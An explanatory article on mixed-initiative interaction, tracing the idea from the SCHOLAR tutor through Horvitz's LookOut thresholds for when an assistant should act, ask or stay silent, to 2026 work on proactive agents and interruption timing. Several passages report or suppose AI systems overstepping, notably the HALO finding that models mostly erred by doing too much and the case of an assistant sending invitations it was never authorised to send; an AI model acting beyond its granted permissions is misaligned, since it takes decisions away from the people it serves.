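# Mixed-initiative interaction: how AI systems and people share the lead when people may not know what they want

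## What is mixed-initiative interaction?

Mixed-initiative interaction is a way for people and computer systems to work together in which either side can take the lead, and the lead can shift between them. In most software, the person leads. A word processor responds to keystrokes, and a search engine responds to queries. In some software, the system always leads, as in a telephone menu that reads out its options in a fixed order whatever the reason for the call. In a mixed-initiative system, either side can ask a question, point something out or start a piece of work without being prompted, and the person can also tell the system to stop. Researchers in artificial intelligence, linguistics and interface design have worked on such systems since about 1970, long before the assistants of autumn 2026, which start work without a new request.

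Suppose an assistant can read a person's email and calendar, and a colleague writes to that person, "Could we talk about the budget some time on Thursday afternoon?" The assistant could do nothing, ask whether the person wants to meet, show the person a draft appointment for Thursday at two, or book the meeting and send the colleague an invitation.

Initiative is control over what happens next in a shared task or conversation. If the assistant does nothing, the person keeps the initiative. If the assistant asks a question, it takes the initiative until the person answers. A draft is a proposal, which takes effect only if the person accepts it, while booking a meeting is an action, because it changes the calendar and commits the person to meeting a colleague.

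Which of the four is best depends on things the assistant cannot see, including the person's goal and preferences. A goal is what the person is trying to bring about now, such as having the meeting or politely getting out of it. Preferences are how they rank the possible outcomes, such as two o'clock over four or a phone call over a meeting room. A person can easily have a goal and no preference, as when they want the matter settled but have never considered whether two is better than four. The assistant has only the message, the calendar and a record of what the person did before. Its user model is whatever it stores or computes from these about the person's goals, knowledge, preferences and habits. A guess that the person probably wants to meet is a provisional inference, held with some uncertainty and open to revision. A user model can hold many such inferences at once, and some will be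 bad. For example, the assistant may infer a habit from three refused Friday meetings when those Fridays just happened to be inconvenient.

Jiang and Arkin (2015) collected the main definitions of mixed initiative in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction* and found no consensus. James Allen of the University of Rochester stressed that each party contributes what it does best, with roles negotiated along the way. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research stressed that users and automated services interleave their contributions as they converge on a solution. Jiang and Arkin added a stricter condition, that initiative is mixed only when each side has the authority to seize it from the other. Many robots described as mixed-initiative fail this condition because they can never interrupt their human operator. Jiang and Arkin also split a task into setting the goal, planning and carrying out the plan,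 and asked which of these both sides can control. For the email, these parts are deciding whether to meet, picking the time and sending the invitation. An assistant might share control over the time but have no say in whether to meet.

### From a geography tutor to dialogue research

The term "mixed-initiative" goes back to SCHOLAR, a tutoring program that held typed conversations with students about the geography of South America. Its author, Jaime Carbonell of the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, used the term in the title of his doctoral thesis, *Mixed-initiative man-computer instructional dialogues* (1970). Jiang and Arkin know of no earlier use.

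Teaching programs of the time ran on "frames", for which a teacher typed in every passage of text, every question and every answer a student might give. A student could answer such a program but could hardly question it, because it had nothing to answer from outside the prepared frames. Carbonell's *AI in CAI* (1970) described SCHOLAR, a program for computer-assisted instruction (CAI) that instead stored its subject as a network of linked facts. SCHOLAR could use this network both to generate questions and to answer the student's. Students could therefore take the lead because of how the program stored knowledge. The same holds for later systems, since a program can only give up control of a conversation if it can cope with where the other party takes it.

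SCHOLAR did much less to model the student. Looking back on the program, Balacheff (2012) suggests that Carbonell was aiming for something closer to conversation with a knowledgeable partner, rather than personalised teaching. The partner would spot errors and steer the talk toward correcting them, without necessarily working out why the student made them. The first mixed-initiative system shared the lead a good deal but had little model of the student, so these are separate abilities. Sharing the lead also did little for learning. In later experiments with SCHOLAR, going over the material a second time in greater depth helped students most, and their freedom to ask questions added only a little.

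By the late 1980s, researchers were studying initiative in ordinary conversation, hoping to make dialogue systems follow some of the same conventions. In 1988, Steve Whittaker and Phil Stenton wrote rules that assigned control according to the type of utterance. Someone who says only "yeah" or "right", or repeats what they just heard, probably has nothing to add, so the other speaker should carry on. Ronnie Smith and Richard Hipp built a spoken system with four settings for how much the computer led, but the setting could not change during a dialogue. Curry Guinn's 1996 system could shift the lead mid-dialogue, giving it to whichever party was more competent at the current subtask.

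### Leading the task and leading the conversation

All this work tracked only one thing, who had the conversational lead. In 1997 Chu-Carroll and Brown argued in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* that there are two things to track. An exchange between a student and an advisor, adapted from theirs, shows why. The student says, "I'll take the language seminar to cover my seminar requirement," and asks, "Who's teaching it?" The advisor answers, "You can't take it, you haven't done the AI course." The student replies, "Then I'll do distributed programming instead."

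In the third line the advisor takes over the conversation by raising prerequisites instead of answering the student's question. But the advisor has not proposed anything, and the student still decides what goes into the timetable. In Chu-Carroll and Brown's terms, the advisor holds the dialogue initiative, the lead in establishing what both parties believe, while the student holds the task initiative, the lead in proposing what they should do. If the advisor had gone on to recommend distributed programming, the advisor would have held both. Similarly, the email assistant takes only the dialogue initiative when it says "Thursday at two clashes with your dentist", but takes both when it asks "Shall I suggest four o'clock?"

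Chu-Carroll and Brown measured how often one party leads the task while the other leads the dialogue. They labelled 1,042 turns from recorded conversations in which two people planned railway freight, one as the manager and the other as the system. The manager led the task while the system led the dialogue in 26.3% of turns, and the roles were reversed in 0.4%. This imbalance is expected from their definitions, because anyone who proposes a step in the task is also asking the other party to agree to it, and so leads the dialogue too.

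The labels are less reliable than these percentages suggest. Three people labelled a tenth of the dialogues, and their agreement (corrected for chance, with 1 as perfect) was 0.69 on who led the dialogue and 0.57 on who led the task. A common rule of thumb is that agreement should be at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. Chu-Carroll and Brown reply that the measure works poorly when one label is much more common than the other, as here, where the system led the task in under 4% of turns. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but it doesn't show that the labels are reliable.

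They also built a model to predict who would lead next. After every turn, it uses eight types of cue to update a running score of the evidence for each party. Some cues are explicit ("Any suggestions?"), some come from the flow of the conversation, such as a silence or a bare "okay", and some depend on the listener judging the last proposal to be invalid, ambiguous or worse than an alternative. The scoring method distinguishes between having no evidence and having equal evidence for both parties, whereas a single probability would be one half in either case. Guessing that whoever held the lead would keep it was right 96.8% of the time for the task and 74.9% for the dialogue. Using the cues raised accuracy to 99.1% and 87.8%.

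The 99.1% overstates how well the model did, because the task lead hardly ever moves in these conversations. The model did badly at the interesting moments, when one party finds a flaw in the other's plan. It missed six of the eleven real shifts in the task lead that followed such a flaw. How much the lead moves also depends on the job. The travel agent led the task in 58% of turns in airline bookings, while the guide led in every turn when one person guided another along a map.

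### How much initiative to share

In a 1999 essay, Allen arranged mixed-initiative systems into levels by how much freedom they give the parties. Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones describe three of these levels in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (2002). The most basic is unsolicited reporting, where a party supplies information out of turn. In their example, a caller to an automated pizza line hears "What size?" and replies that they'd like a sausage pizza. A good system notes the sausage, asks for the size again and later skips the question about toppings. Even this level takes some flexibility, because by their count the three details of a pizza order can arrive in 13 patterns, and the caller departs from the script in all but one.

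The second level is the subdialogue, in which one party opens a side conversation to clear something up and then returns to the main business. The top level is negotiated initiative, in which the parties discuss who should lead. The paper's example is a couple who both come home with news and have to settle who goes first. At the first level, the email assistant might mention that Thursday is a public holiday while the person is busy with something else. At the second, it might ask which Thursday the colleague means. At the third, it might ask, "Do you want to sort this out with your colleague, or shall I?"

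Yang, Heeman and Hollingshead (2004), in *Towards understanding mixed-initiative in task-oriented dialogues*, found that whoever opens a segment of conversation keeps control of it, which limits when the other speaker can show initiative.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object to using levels at all. They trace the practice to a ten-step scale of automation that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for underwater robots, and they see its influence in Allen's scheme. They argue that levels imply more power at each step, which is not always true. A party that fetches options may have more influence than the one that chooses among them, if it can also filter the options and the other party has no independent way to find out what was left out. For example, an assistant that offers two free slots on Thursday without mentioning a third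 has considerable influence over the meeting time, even though it only makes suggestions. Allen's levels are still useful for describing what a party may do in a conversation, but they are a poor measure of how much it influences the result.

The levels also leave open what the parties share besides turns. At Rochester, Allen and George Ferguson built planning assistants, including TRIPS, in which the person and the system worked on a plan that both could refer to. *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2005) describes their design, in which goals and other joint commitments can come from either side. *Mixed-Initiative Systems for Collaborative Problem Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2007) adds that real collaboration requires reasoning, planning, execution and learning. COLLAGEN, a system from Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories,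 organised the history of an interaction by the goals each step served.

Suppose the budget talk is one step toward sending a grant application on Friday. An assistant that shares only the turns of the conversation can only settle the time of the talk. One that shares the plan can notice that the figures have to reach the colleague before Thursday. If the colleague cancels, it can tell that the application is at risk, as well as that a slot has opened up. It also has a reason to speak up even when the last remark didn't call for a response.

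### Direct manipulation or agents

While dialogue researchers worked out how people and software could share the lead, interface designers argued over whether software should ever take it. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated this question in public twice in 1997, when Microsoft's Office Assistant, an animated paper clip, was offering help to people writing letters. Excerpts from the debates appeared as Shneiderman and Maes (1997), *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

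Shneiderman had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the result within about a tenth of a second and can reverse what they did. The first argument for it was about perception. Shneiderman showed a chart of some 4,700 juvenile court cases, plotted by the offender's age and the number of days until the authorities decided on a treatment plan. Odd lines across the chart looked like a bug in the program but turned out to be drug raids, in which groups of young people from one county were brought in on the same day on the same charge. A person looking at the chart notices the lines at once, though nobody would have told an agent to look for them.

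The second argument was that people can take responsibility for an outcome if they can see what a system is doing and predict what it will do next. Shneiderman said that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automatic systems they can't predict, sometimes just when those systems would have helped. According to the summary from CHI 97 (1997), the conference that hosted the second debate, this side believed that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

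Maes used "software agent" to mean a program that knows a user's habits and interests, adapts as those interests change, keeps running while the user does other things, and takes the initiative. Maes argued that people needed such programs because computing had changed. Twenty years earlier, everything on a computer was where its owner had put it. Now computers were connected to a vast, unstructured network that changed constantly, more and more users had no training, and people had more to keep track of. An overloaded person eventually has to delegate, and better controls don't remove that need. Maes would not repair a car engine even with a perfect interface for doing it. Kasbah, one of the lab's agents, could sell a second-hand CD for its owner. The owner could tell it to start at twelve dollars, go no lower than nine within two months, and bargain hard until near the end.

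Neither speaker presented measurements comparing the two kinds of interface, although Shneiderman pleaded with the audience to run such studies. Maes also pointed out that Shneiderman's examples involved professionals and well-organised data, while the agents served casual users of a disorderly Web. When asked about hospitals and cockpits, Maes said the lab had deliberately chosen problems where mistakes do little harm, because an agent that is always right would be very hard to build. Much of the disagreement comes down to how much harm a mistake can do, since a wrongly booked meeting can cause more trouble than a wrongly suggested web page.

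On the rest, Maes and Shneiderman were closer than the debate's billing suggested. Maes opened by calling agents a complement to direct manipulation, and insisted that users must understand an agent and be able to bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", welcoming adaptive methods behind the interface so long as the part people see stayed predictable. Shneiderman also praised a line on one of Maes's slides, "Make the user model available to the user", and complained that most work on agents did not do this. An accident at the second debate illustrated the problem. Maes had called Shneiderman's autofocus camera a sort of agent, and a colleague was using that camera to photograph the event. Most of the pictures came out blurred because the camera focused on whatever was at the centre of the frame, which was a poster behind the speakers, and the photographer didn't know.

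Two years later, Marti Hearst presented mixed initiative as the way to resolve the dispute in an introduction to *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, a set of essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues. Hearst's example was AIDE, a data-exploration program that suggests what to do next and also takes direction from the user. Horvitz's essay, *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, proposed combining direct control and automation rather than choosing between them.

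In the email example, the assistant writes its draft into the same appointment form that the person would have filled in by hand. The system starts the work, as Maes wanted, and the person sees an ordinary form, as Shneiderman wanted, which they can correct with a click or throw away. This addresses the worry about visible control, at least for proposals, but does less for predictability. A button does the same thing every time, whereas an assistant that offers help only when its guess is strong enough may treat two emails differently even though they look alike to the person reading them. Combining the two approaches also leaves open how strong a guess has to be before the assistant asks a question, drafts an appointment or books it. Horvitz (1999) tried to work that out with LookOut, a program that read email for signs of a meeting.

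## When should a system act, ask or do nothing?

LookOut ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. Each time someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the message would make them want to check their calendar or schedule something. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked the person, or acted. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz used LookOut to illustrate a general rule for choosing among these three responses, and researchers were still extending that rule in 2026.

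### How LookOut worked

The probability came from a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. In *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action*, a patent on the same method, Horvitz (2003) adds that the classifier could use phrases like "let's meet" as well as single words. It could also use the address line, since a message from a manager to one person is more likely to lead to a meeting than a message from somebody else to a large group. LookOut kept learning from its user by storing a message as a new relevant example if the person opened the calendar soon after reading it.

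When the probability was high, LookOut worked out a date and time from the text, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the person to edit and save. It interpreted "tomorrow" in yesterday's message as today, and used an approximate time for lunch. If it couldn't determine the day, it showed the most relevant week and left the rest to the person. Horvitz argued that even a wrong guess leaves the person near the right place in the calendar.

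At middling probabilities, LookOut asked before acting. In one mode, an animated character asked the question aloud, and the person could reply "sure" or "go away", or ignore it. If the person didn't answer, the character waited (longer if the probability was high or it heard a "hmmm"), then made an apologetic gesture and vanished. Horvitz wanted it to resemble a courteous butler. LookOut also delayed its offers based on the length of the message, so that the person could finish reading.

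LookOut's most autonomous response, which Horvitz calls an action, is really a proposal, because nothing enters the calendar until the person saves it. The patent also describes a version that does act. Given an email reading "How about lunch on Thursday?", it writes "Lunch with Bob" into Thursday's calendar by itself. The same rule covers both versions, though a mistake does more harm in the version that acts.

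### The rule for acting

Call the goal G and the action A. In the email example, G is the person's goal of meeting the colleague on Thursday, and A is booking the meeting and sending the invitation. The system doesn't know whether G is true, but it has a probability p for it, given the evidence in the message. There are then four possible outcomes, and each gets a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good that outcome is for the person:

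- u(A,G): the system acts, and the person has the goal.
- u(A,¬G): the system acts, and the person doesn't have the goal.
- u(¬A,G): the system does nothing, and the person has the goal.
- u(¬A,¬G): the system does nothing, and the person doesn't have the goal.

The expected utility of a choice is the average of its two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

eu(A) = p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

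eu(¬A) = p · u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A,¬G)

The system should act when eu(A) is the larger of the two. To find where they are equal, set one expression equal to the other and collect the terms in p on one side:

p · [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p) · [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The left bracket is what the person gains from a wanted action, and the right bracket is what they lose from an unwanted one. Solving for p gives the action threshold:

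p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

The threshold probability for acting is the loss from an unwanted action divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a wanted one. If the loss and gain are equal, the system should act whenever the person is more likely than not to have the goal. If the loss is nine times the gain, the system needs to be 90% sure.

Here are some made-up utilities for the email, including two for asking, which come into play below.

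| | Person wants the meeting | Person doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Book it | 1 | 0.2 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.8 |

If the assistant books a meeting the person didn't want, they have to cancel it and apologise, so that outcome is worth only 0.2. If it does nothing when they did want to meet, they have to book the meeting themselves or may forget to, so that outcome is worth 0.4. The right choice is worth 1 in either case, so an unwanted booking loses 0.8 and a wanted one gains 0.6. The assistant should therefore book only when the probability that the person wants the meeting is above p*, which is 0.8 / 1.4, or about 0.57.

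The threshold depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more damage when the person is absorbed in another task. If that lowers u(A,¬G) from 0.2 to 0, the threshold rises to 0.63. Someone in a rush loses more when the assistant fails to help, and if that lowers u(¬A,G) from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold falls to 0.47. An assistant that estimates a 0.6 probability that the person wants a meeting booked would therefore book it on an ordinary afternoon but do nothing while the person is absorbed in a report. This behaviour is sensible, but it is also the kind of unpredictability that worried Shneiderman.

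### Adding a question

Asking works as a third option, D (for dialogue), with two utilities of its own:

eu(D) = p · u(D,G) + (1 − p) · u(D,¬G)

A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but when the person does want the action, asking first is a little worse than simply doing it. Under these conditions asking tends to be best in the middle of the range. The same algebra as before gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting:

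p*(¬A,D) = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)] + [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)])

p*(D,A) = [u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(D,G)])

With the numbers in the table, the two thresholds are 0.2 / 0.65 = 0.31 and 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.80. The assistant stays silent below 0.31, asks between 0.31 and 0.80, and books the meeting above 0.80. The old threshold of 0.57 no longer matters, because at that point asking is better than booking or staying silent.

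How wide the range for asking is depends on how annoying the questions are. Take 0.1 off both utilities of asking, perhaps because the assistant has already asked several things today, and the range shrinks to between 0.46 and 0.67. Take off more than about 0.17 and asking is never the best option. (Both utilities combine the bother of the question with the usefulness of the answer, which are easier to estimate separately.)

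The method also works with more than three options. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats Horvitz's rule as a special case of a more general result. Each option's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against p. The best option is the one with the highest line, so the choice can change only where two lines cross. If the line for a more intrusive option always rises at least as steeply as the line for a less intrusive one, a higher p never makes the system choose a less intrusive option.

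Suppose the assistant can also show a draft appointment, which is worth 0.9 if the person wants the meeting and 0.7 if they don't. The assistant then stays silent if the probability that the person wants the meeting is below 0.31, asks if it is between 0.31 and 0.67, shows a draft if it is between 0.67 and 0.83, and books the meeting if it is higher. Over most of the range where the assistant shows a draft, it would have asked if drafting weren't an option.

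Few people could say what a missed meeting is worth on a scale from 0 to 1. LookOut had default utilities that users could replace, but it also let them set the two thresholds directly. In the patent's example, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.7, so LookOut asks the user about a message with a probability of 0.6. The patent suggests that a user with little patience for mistakes might set the upper threshold at 90%, while one who has come to trust the system and is tired of confirming things might choose 70%. Horvitz notes that setting a threshold implicitly says something about the user's utilities. By the formula, an upper threshold of 90% means that the benefit of asking first when the person doesn't want the action is nine times the loss from asking when they do. At 70%, it is a little over twice the loss.

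Cautious users could also switch off the automatic responses. LookOut then acted only when they clicked its icon, though they could have it put a red check mark on the icon whenever it would otherwise have stepped in. Hovering over the icon showed what LookOut would have done. Users could therefore easily check whether its guesses were good before letting it act on them.

### The twelve principles

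The decision rule belongs to a list of twelve design principles in the same paper. They address five problems.

| Problem | Principles | In LookOut |
|---|---|---|
| The automation may not be worth having | Offer real value over doing the job by hand (1) | Saves finding the day and typing in the details |
| The system doesn't know what the person wants | Take uncertainty about goals into account (2); ask in order to settle the uncertainties that matter (5); keep learning by observation (12) | Estimates a probability, asks at middling values, and learns from when the person opens the calendar |
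| Stepping in has costs | Consider the person's attention when timing a service (3); weigh costs, benefits and uncertainties when choosing what to do (4) | Compares the probability with the thresholds and gives the person time to read |
| The guess may be wrong | Let the person start and stop the service directly (6); keep poor guesses cheap (7); do less when less certain (8); let the person refine the result (9) | Keeps an icon on screen, withdraws unanswered questions, shows a week instead of guessing a day, and leaves the appointment open to editing |
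| The system has to be tolerable to work with | Follow ordinary social courtesies (10); remember recent interactions so that the person can refer back to them (11) | Apologises and leaves when the person is busy |

Only the fourth principle is the decision rule itself, but the principles about wrong guesses change the rule's inputs. If the assistant fills in a form that the person can close with one click, instead of booking the meeting, the value of a mistake might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. With the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for acting falls from 0.57 to 0.40, or from 0.80 to 0.57 if asking is also an option. A designer who can't make the system guess better can often make its mistakes less harmful, so that it can help more often on the same evidence.

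The list is a set of design recommendations, and Horvitz doesn't test whether following them helps. The paper reports how long several users read a message before turning to the calendar, but it doesn't compare people's scheduling with and without LookOut.

### What the rule takes for granted

The derivation is valid, so any errors must come from its assumptions. It assumes that there is a single candidate goal, that the utilities are known, that the probability is reliable, and that the person either has the goal or doesn't.

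With a single goal, ¬G in the email example covers everyone who doesn't want to meet on Thursday, and the table gives silence a utility of 1 for all of them. But some of these people want to decline politely, and silence doesn't do that for them. If they make up half of the ¬G cases and silence is worth only 0.4 to them, u(¬A,¬G) drops to 0.7 and p* falls from 0.57 to 0.45. Accounting for people who want to decline therefore makes the assistant book the meeting at a lower probability that the person wants it. The arithmetic is right, since silence has become a worse option, but the assistant should draft a polite refusal for these people. That option appears only when declining is treated as a separate goal.

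*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list several guesses about what the user intends and weight each one. It scores each possible action against every guess and averages the scores by weight, so an action that does fairly well under all the likely guesses can beat one that is perfect under only one. REVOIR also allows for the person correcting the system after it acts, which Horvitz's equations include only as part of the utility of acting wrongly. When corrections are easy to make, asking first often brings no benefit. Language models don't seem to learn to weigh actions this way just by reasoning for longer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort went up, and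 failed to adapt their questions to the situation.

The utilities are a harder problem. Horvitz assumes that the designer or the user supplies them, and REVOIR likewise lets the user set the costs. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) describes a controller for software agents. For each available option, the controller predicts whether the task will succeed, the interaction cost and the likelihood of a critical error, then combines these predictions using a utility function fixed in advance. According to the paper, the controller can rank the options wrongly even when its predictions are accurate, if the options' utilities are close together.

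Slight errors in the estimated probability can change the assistant's choice, but the resulting mistakes are usually small. In the email example, at a probability of 0.78, asking is worth 0.839 and booking is worth 0.824, so the wrong choice would be worth only 0.015 less. Errors in the utilities can do much more damage. If a cancelled invitation would embarrass the user in front of an important client, a utility of 0.2 is far too high, and the assistant will keep booking meetings it shouldn't even if it estimates every probability perfectly. The rule also counts only what an outcome is worth to the user, so it ignores the effect on a colleague who receives an invitation and then a cancellation.

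The probability has to be calibrated, which means that about 80% of the messages given a probability of 0.8 concern something the person wants to schedule. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews ways for agents built on large language models (LLMs) to measure their own uncertainty, notes that a trigger for handing over a decision depends on how well confidence matches correctness. Half of the messages in LookOut's initial training set were relevant to the calendar, but in a real inbox the share might be one in ten. If nobody corrects for the difference, a message that should get a probability of 0.31 will get 0.80. In the email example, the range for asking runs from 0.31 to 0.80, so the assistant would be close to booking a meeting without asking when the true probability barely justifies a question. LookOut's continued learning could reduce such an error over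 time, but Horvitz gives no figures for how well calibrated it was.

A system that learns while in use can detect when a person rejects a bad suggestion, but when it stays silent, it often gets no evidence of whether help would have been welcome. Tang and colleagues warn that training on acceptances therefore favours the moments when people easily say yes, and can overlook people who needed help but were never offered it. LookOut partly avoided this problem because it could detect when people opened the calendar themselves. An assistant gets no such signal when the person never thought of the help they needed.

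Sometimes the person hasn't decided whether to meet. A probability of 0.5 normally means that an answer exists but the system lacks the information to predict it. In this case there is no answer yet, and a question may prompt the person to form one.

The equations also cover only a single decision. In Tang and colleagues' model, a system that stays silent can still act later, and the value of silence includes what the system may learn in the meantime. Suppose the probability that the person wants to meet is 0.5, and they have started typing a reply that will show whether they do. In the original table, staying silent is worth 0.7 and asking is worth 0.825. But if the assistant can wait for the reply and then book the meeting a few minutes late, at a utility of 0.9, waiting is worth 0.95.

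For similar reasons, Tang and colleagues argue that offering help whenever the probability of a need passes a fixed threshold isn't generally the best policy. Two emails can be equally likely to call for a meeting, but the assistant can offer much better help with one that names a time than with one where it has to guess the time.

### The activation problem

LookOut considered one service for one message at a time. An assistant that is always running could respond to many things, and usually nobody has asked it to respond to any of them. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) uses the term "activation problem" for the question of whether such a system should do anything, and if so, when and how.

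Ferreira describes an assistant that detects three things within a short interval: a critical warning from a system at the user's work, a burst of family messages about a school event, and a health alert because the user hasn't moved for hours. The assistant should raise the work warning first. The health alert can wait for a pause, and the assistant can summarize the school messages later. But if the family wrote that one of the children was hurt and on the way to hospital, their messages would take priority, and the work warning could wait or go to a colleague. Even an assistant that detects all three fails if it interrupts the user three times or raises the wrong item first.

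Acting, asking and doing nothing are too few options, so Ferreira adds monitoring (continuing to watch), deferring (raising the matter later), escalating (passing it to someone better placed) and refraining (deliberately leaving it alone). The proposed system holds a set of standing commitments, such as looking after the user's deadlines. It estimates how ready each relevant commitment is to become behaviour and compares that estimate with a threshold that depends on the context. The threshold rises when a matter is sensitive, risky or uncertain, or when an interruption would be disruptive. It falls when the matter is urgent or inaction could do harm. From the commitments that pass the threshold, the system takes up the one most needed in the situation, then picks the best permitted response. That response may be to wait or do nothing, because passing the threshold means only that the system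 should decide how to respond.

Horvitz already covers some of this. LookOut delayed its offers until the person had had time to read, and after doing nothing it kept watching for the next message. Most of the other options can be added to the rule as extra lines on the graph. For example, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) adds escalation and proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy at each step is to escalate whenever the system's confidence is at or below some threshold. The threshold is easy to find at the last step. Let b be the probability that the system's own answer is right, q the probability that the helper's is, L the loss from a wrong answer and γ the added loss from escalating. Answering has an expected loss of (1 − b)L and escalating has an expected loss of γ + (1 − q)L, so the system should escalate when b is below q − γ/L. If the helper is right 95% of the time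 and γ is a tenth of L, the system should escalate when b is below 0.85.

To an outsider, refraining looks the same as not noticing, and Horvitz's table marks both as ¬A (no action). Ferreira wants the system to record which one happened, so that a user who asks why the assistant never mentioned the health alert can find out whether it missed the alert or chose to keep quiet. Such a record seems worth having even for a system that otherwise follows Horvitz's rule.

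Ferreira's paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It leaves the system's builder to choose the formulas for readiness, the bar and the value of each response, so it can't give a threshold for the meeting email as Horvitz's rule can. Ferreira also acknowledges that anyone who can make a message look urgent can lower the bar, which is what phishing emails try to do to people.

Some evidence suggests that current models often make these choices poorly. In *HALO* (2026), people judged 8,000 responses from ten models in situations where the model could notify the user, prepare something, carry out a task or stay silent. They found 72.88% of responses acceptable for the best proprietary model and 56.63% for the best open-source one. They rejected responses mostly because the model had done too much. These results don't test Ferreira's proposal, but they suggest that giving a model more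 options isn't enough by itself.

Ferreira's more serious addition concerns authority. Under Horvitz's rule, a system compares how good the outcomes are for the person, but doesn't check whether the person has allowed it to bring them about. LookOut's users could set its thresholds, but Ferreira doesn't count this as authorisation. A threshold adjusts a service the system already provides, whereas Ferreira defines a mandate as a revocable record by which the person gives the system a task.

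The distinction between a setting and a mandate is less clear than it sounds. Ferreira accepts that setting a thermostat creates a minimal mandate, because it gives the device a temperature to maintain. Someone who sets LookOut's upper threshold to 0.7, knowing that it will fill in an appointment whenever it is at least that sure, has done something rather similar. Ferreira allows that the same setting can be a mandate if the person records it as an act of delegation. But then whether it is a mandate depends on what the person meant by it, which we can't tell from the number 0.7.

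Tang and colleagues argue that giving unauthorised actions a very low utility doesn't reliably rule them out, because a large enough benefit elsewhere in the sum can outweigh any such penalty. In their model, the system keeps a record of what the person has permitted and removes every unauthorised action before comparing utilities. The record changes only when the person verifiably gives, alters or withdraws permission. For example, someone who has accepted a hundred draft appointments will very likely want the next one, but they haven't authorised the assistant to start sending invitations.

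A lack of permission can change the answer even when the assistant is nearly certain. In the email example, at a probability of 0.95, booking the meeting is worth 0.96, asking is worth 0.85 and doing nothing is worth 0.43, so Horvitz's rule has the assistant book it. If the person has never allowed the assistant to send invitations, booking is not allowed, and the best remaining option is to ask.

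## When is a good moment to interrupt?

Help that suits the person and the situation can still feel disruptive if it comes at the wrong moment. *When Should an AI Act?* (2026), a design model for AI agents, treats this as a separate principle. For example, an assistant may correctly infer that someone wants to discuss the budget on Thursday, but ask about the meeting while they are halfway through writing a difficult sentence in a report. They answer, and then can't remember how the sentence was going to end. The same question ten minutes later would barely have disturbed them.

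Interruption cost is what a person loses in attention, time or goodwill when a system interrupts them. Horvitz's rule subtracts it from the utility of any response that the person has to notice. In the email example, at even odds that the person wants the meeting, asking was worth 0.825 and staying silent 0.7. If interrupting the person mid-sentence lowers the value of asking by a further 0.2, asking now is worth only 0.625, so the assistant should stay silent. But if it can wait until the person finishes the report, the interruption might take off only 0.05, and the delay another 0.02. Asking later is then worth 0.755, more than asking now or staying silent. The odds that the person wants the meeting are the same in each case, so to time its question well, the assistant also has to estimate how busy the person is and how quickly its help loses value.

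### LookOut's timing model

To decide how long LookOut should wait, Horvitz recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. This time increased with message length along an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). It barely changed among short messages, rose steeply for medium-length ones and flattened out for long ones, perhaps because people skim a long message for the part that matters. The published example comes from one user and covers messages of up to about 2,500 bytes, or some 400 words, and delays of up to ten seconds.

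LookOut came with a default curve based on these studies. It could also learn a user's own timing by watching them work, or wait for a fixed time that the user chose. Horvitz describes two ways to use a timing model. The system can let the utilities change over time, or it can decide whether to offer help and then hold any offer until the person is likely to be ready.

The data show when people went to the calendar unprompted, which may not be when they would have welcomed an offer. The delay is also based on message length, so it is the same whether the person is reading quietly or has just picked up the phone.

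### Putting a price on attention

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, tackled the wider problem of when a computer should announce a new email. Their method compares the cost of breaking in now with the cost of letting the message wait. The expected cost of an alert A is

ECA = Σⱼ C(A, Fⱼ) · p(Fⱼ | E)

Each Fⱼ is a possible state of attention, such as concentrated writing, browsing or casual conversation. C(A, Fⱼ) is the cost of the alert in that state, and p(Fⱼ | E) is the probability of the state given the evidence E, which includes the person's calendar, the time of day, their typing and mouse movements, and office sounds that suggest a conversation.

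The value of the alert is the expected time until the person would have seen the message anyway, multiplied by the expected loss for each minute of delay. The system should alert the person only if this value exceeds the expected cost of alerting (ECA).

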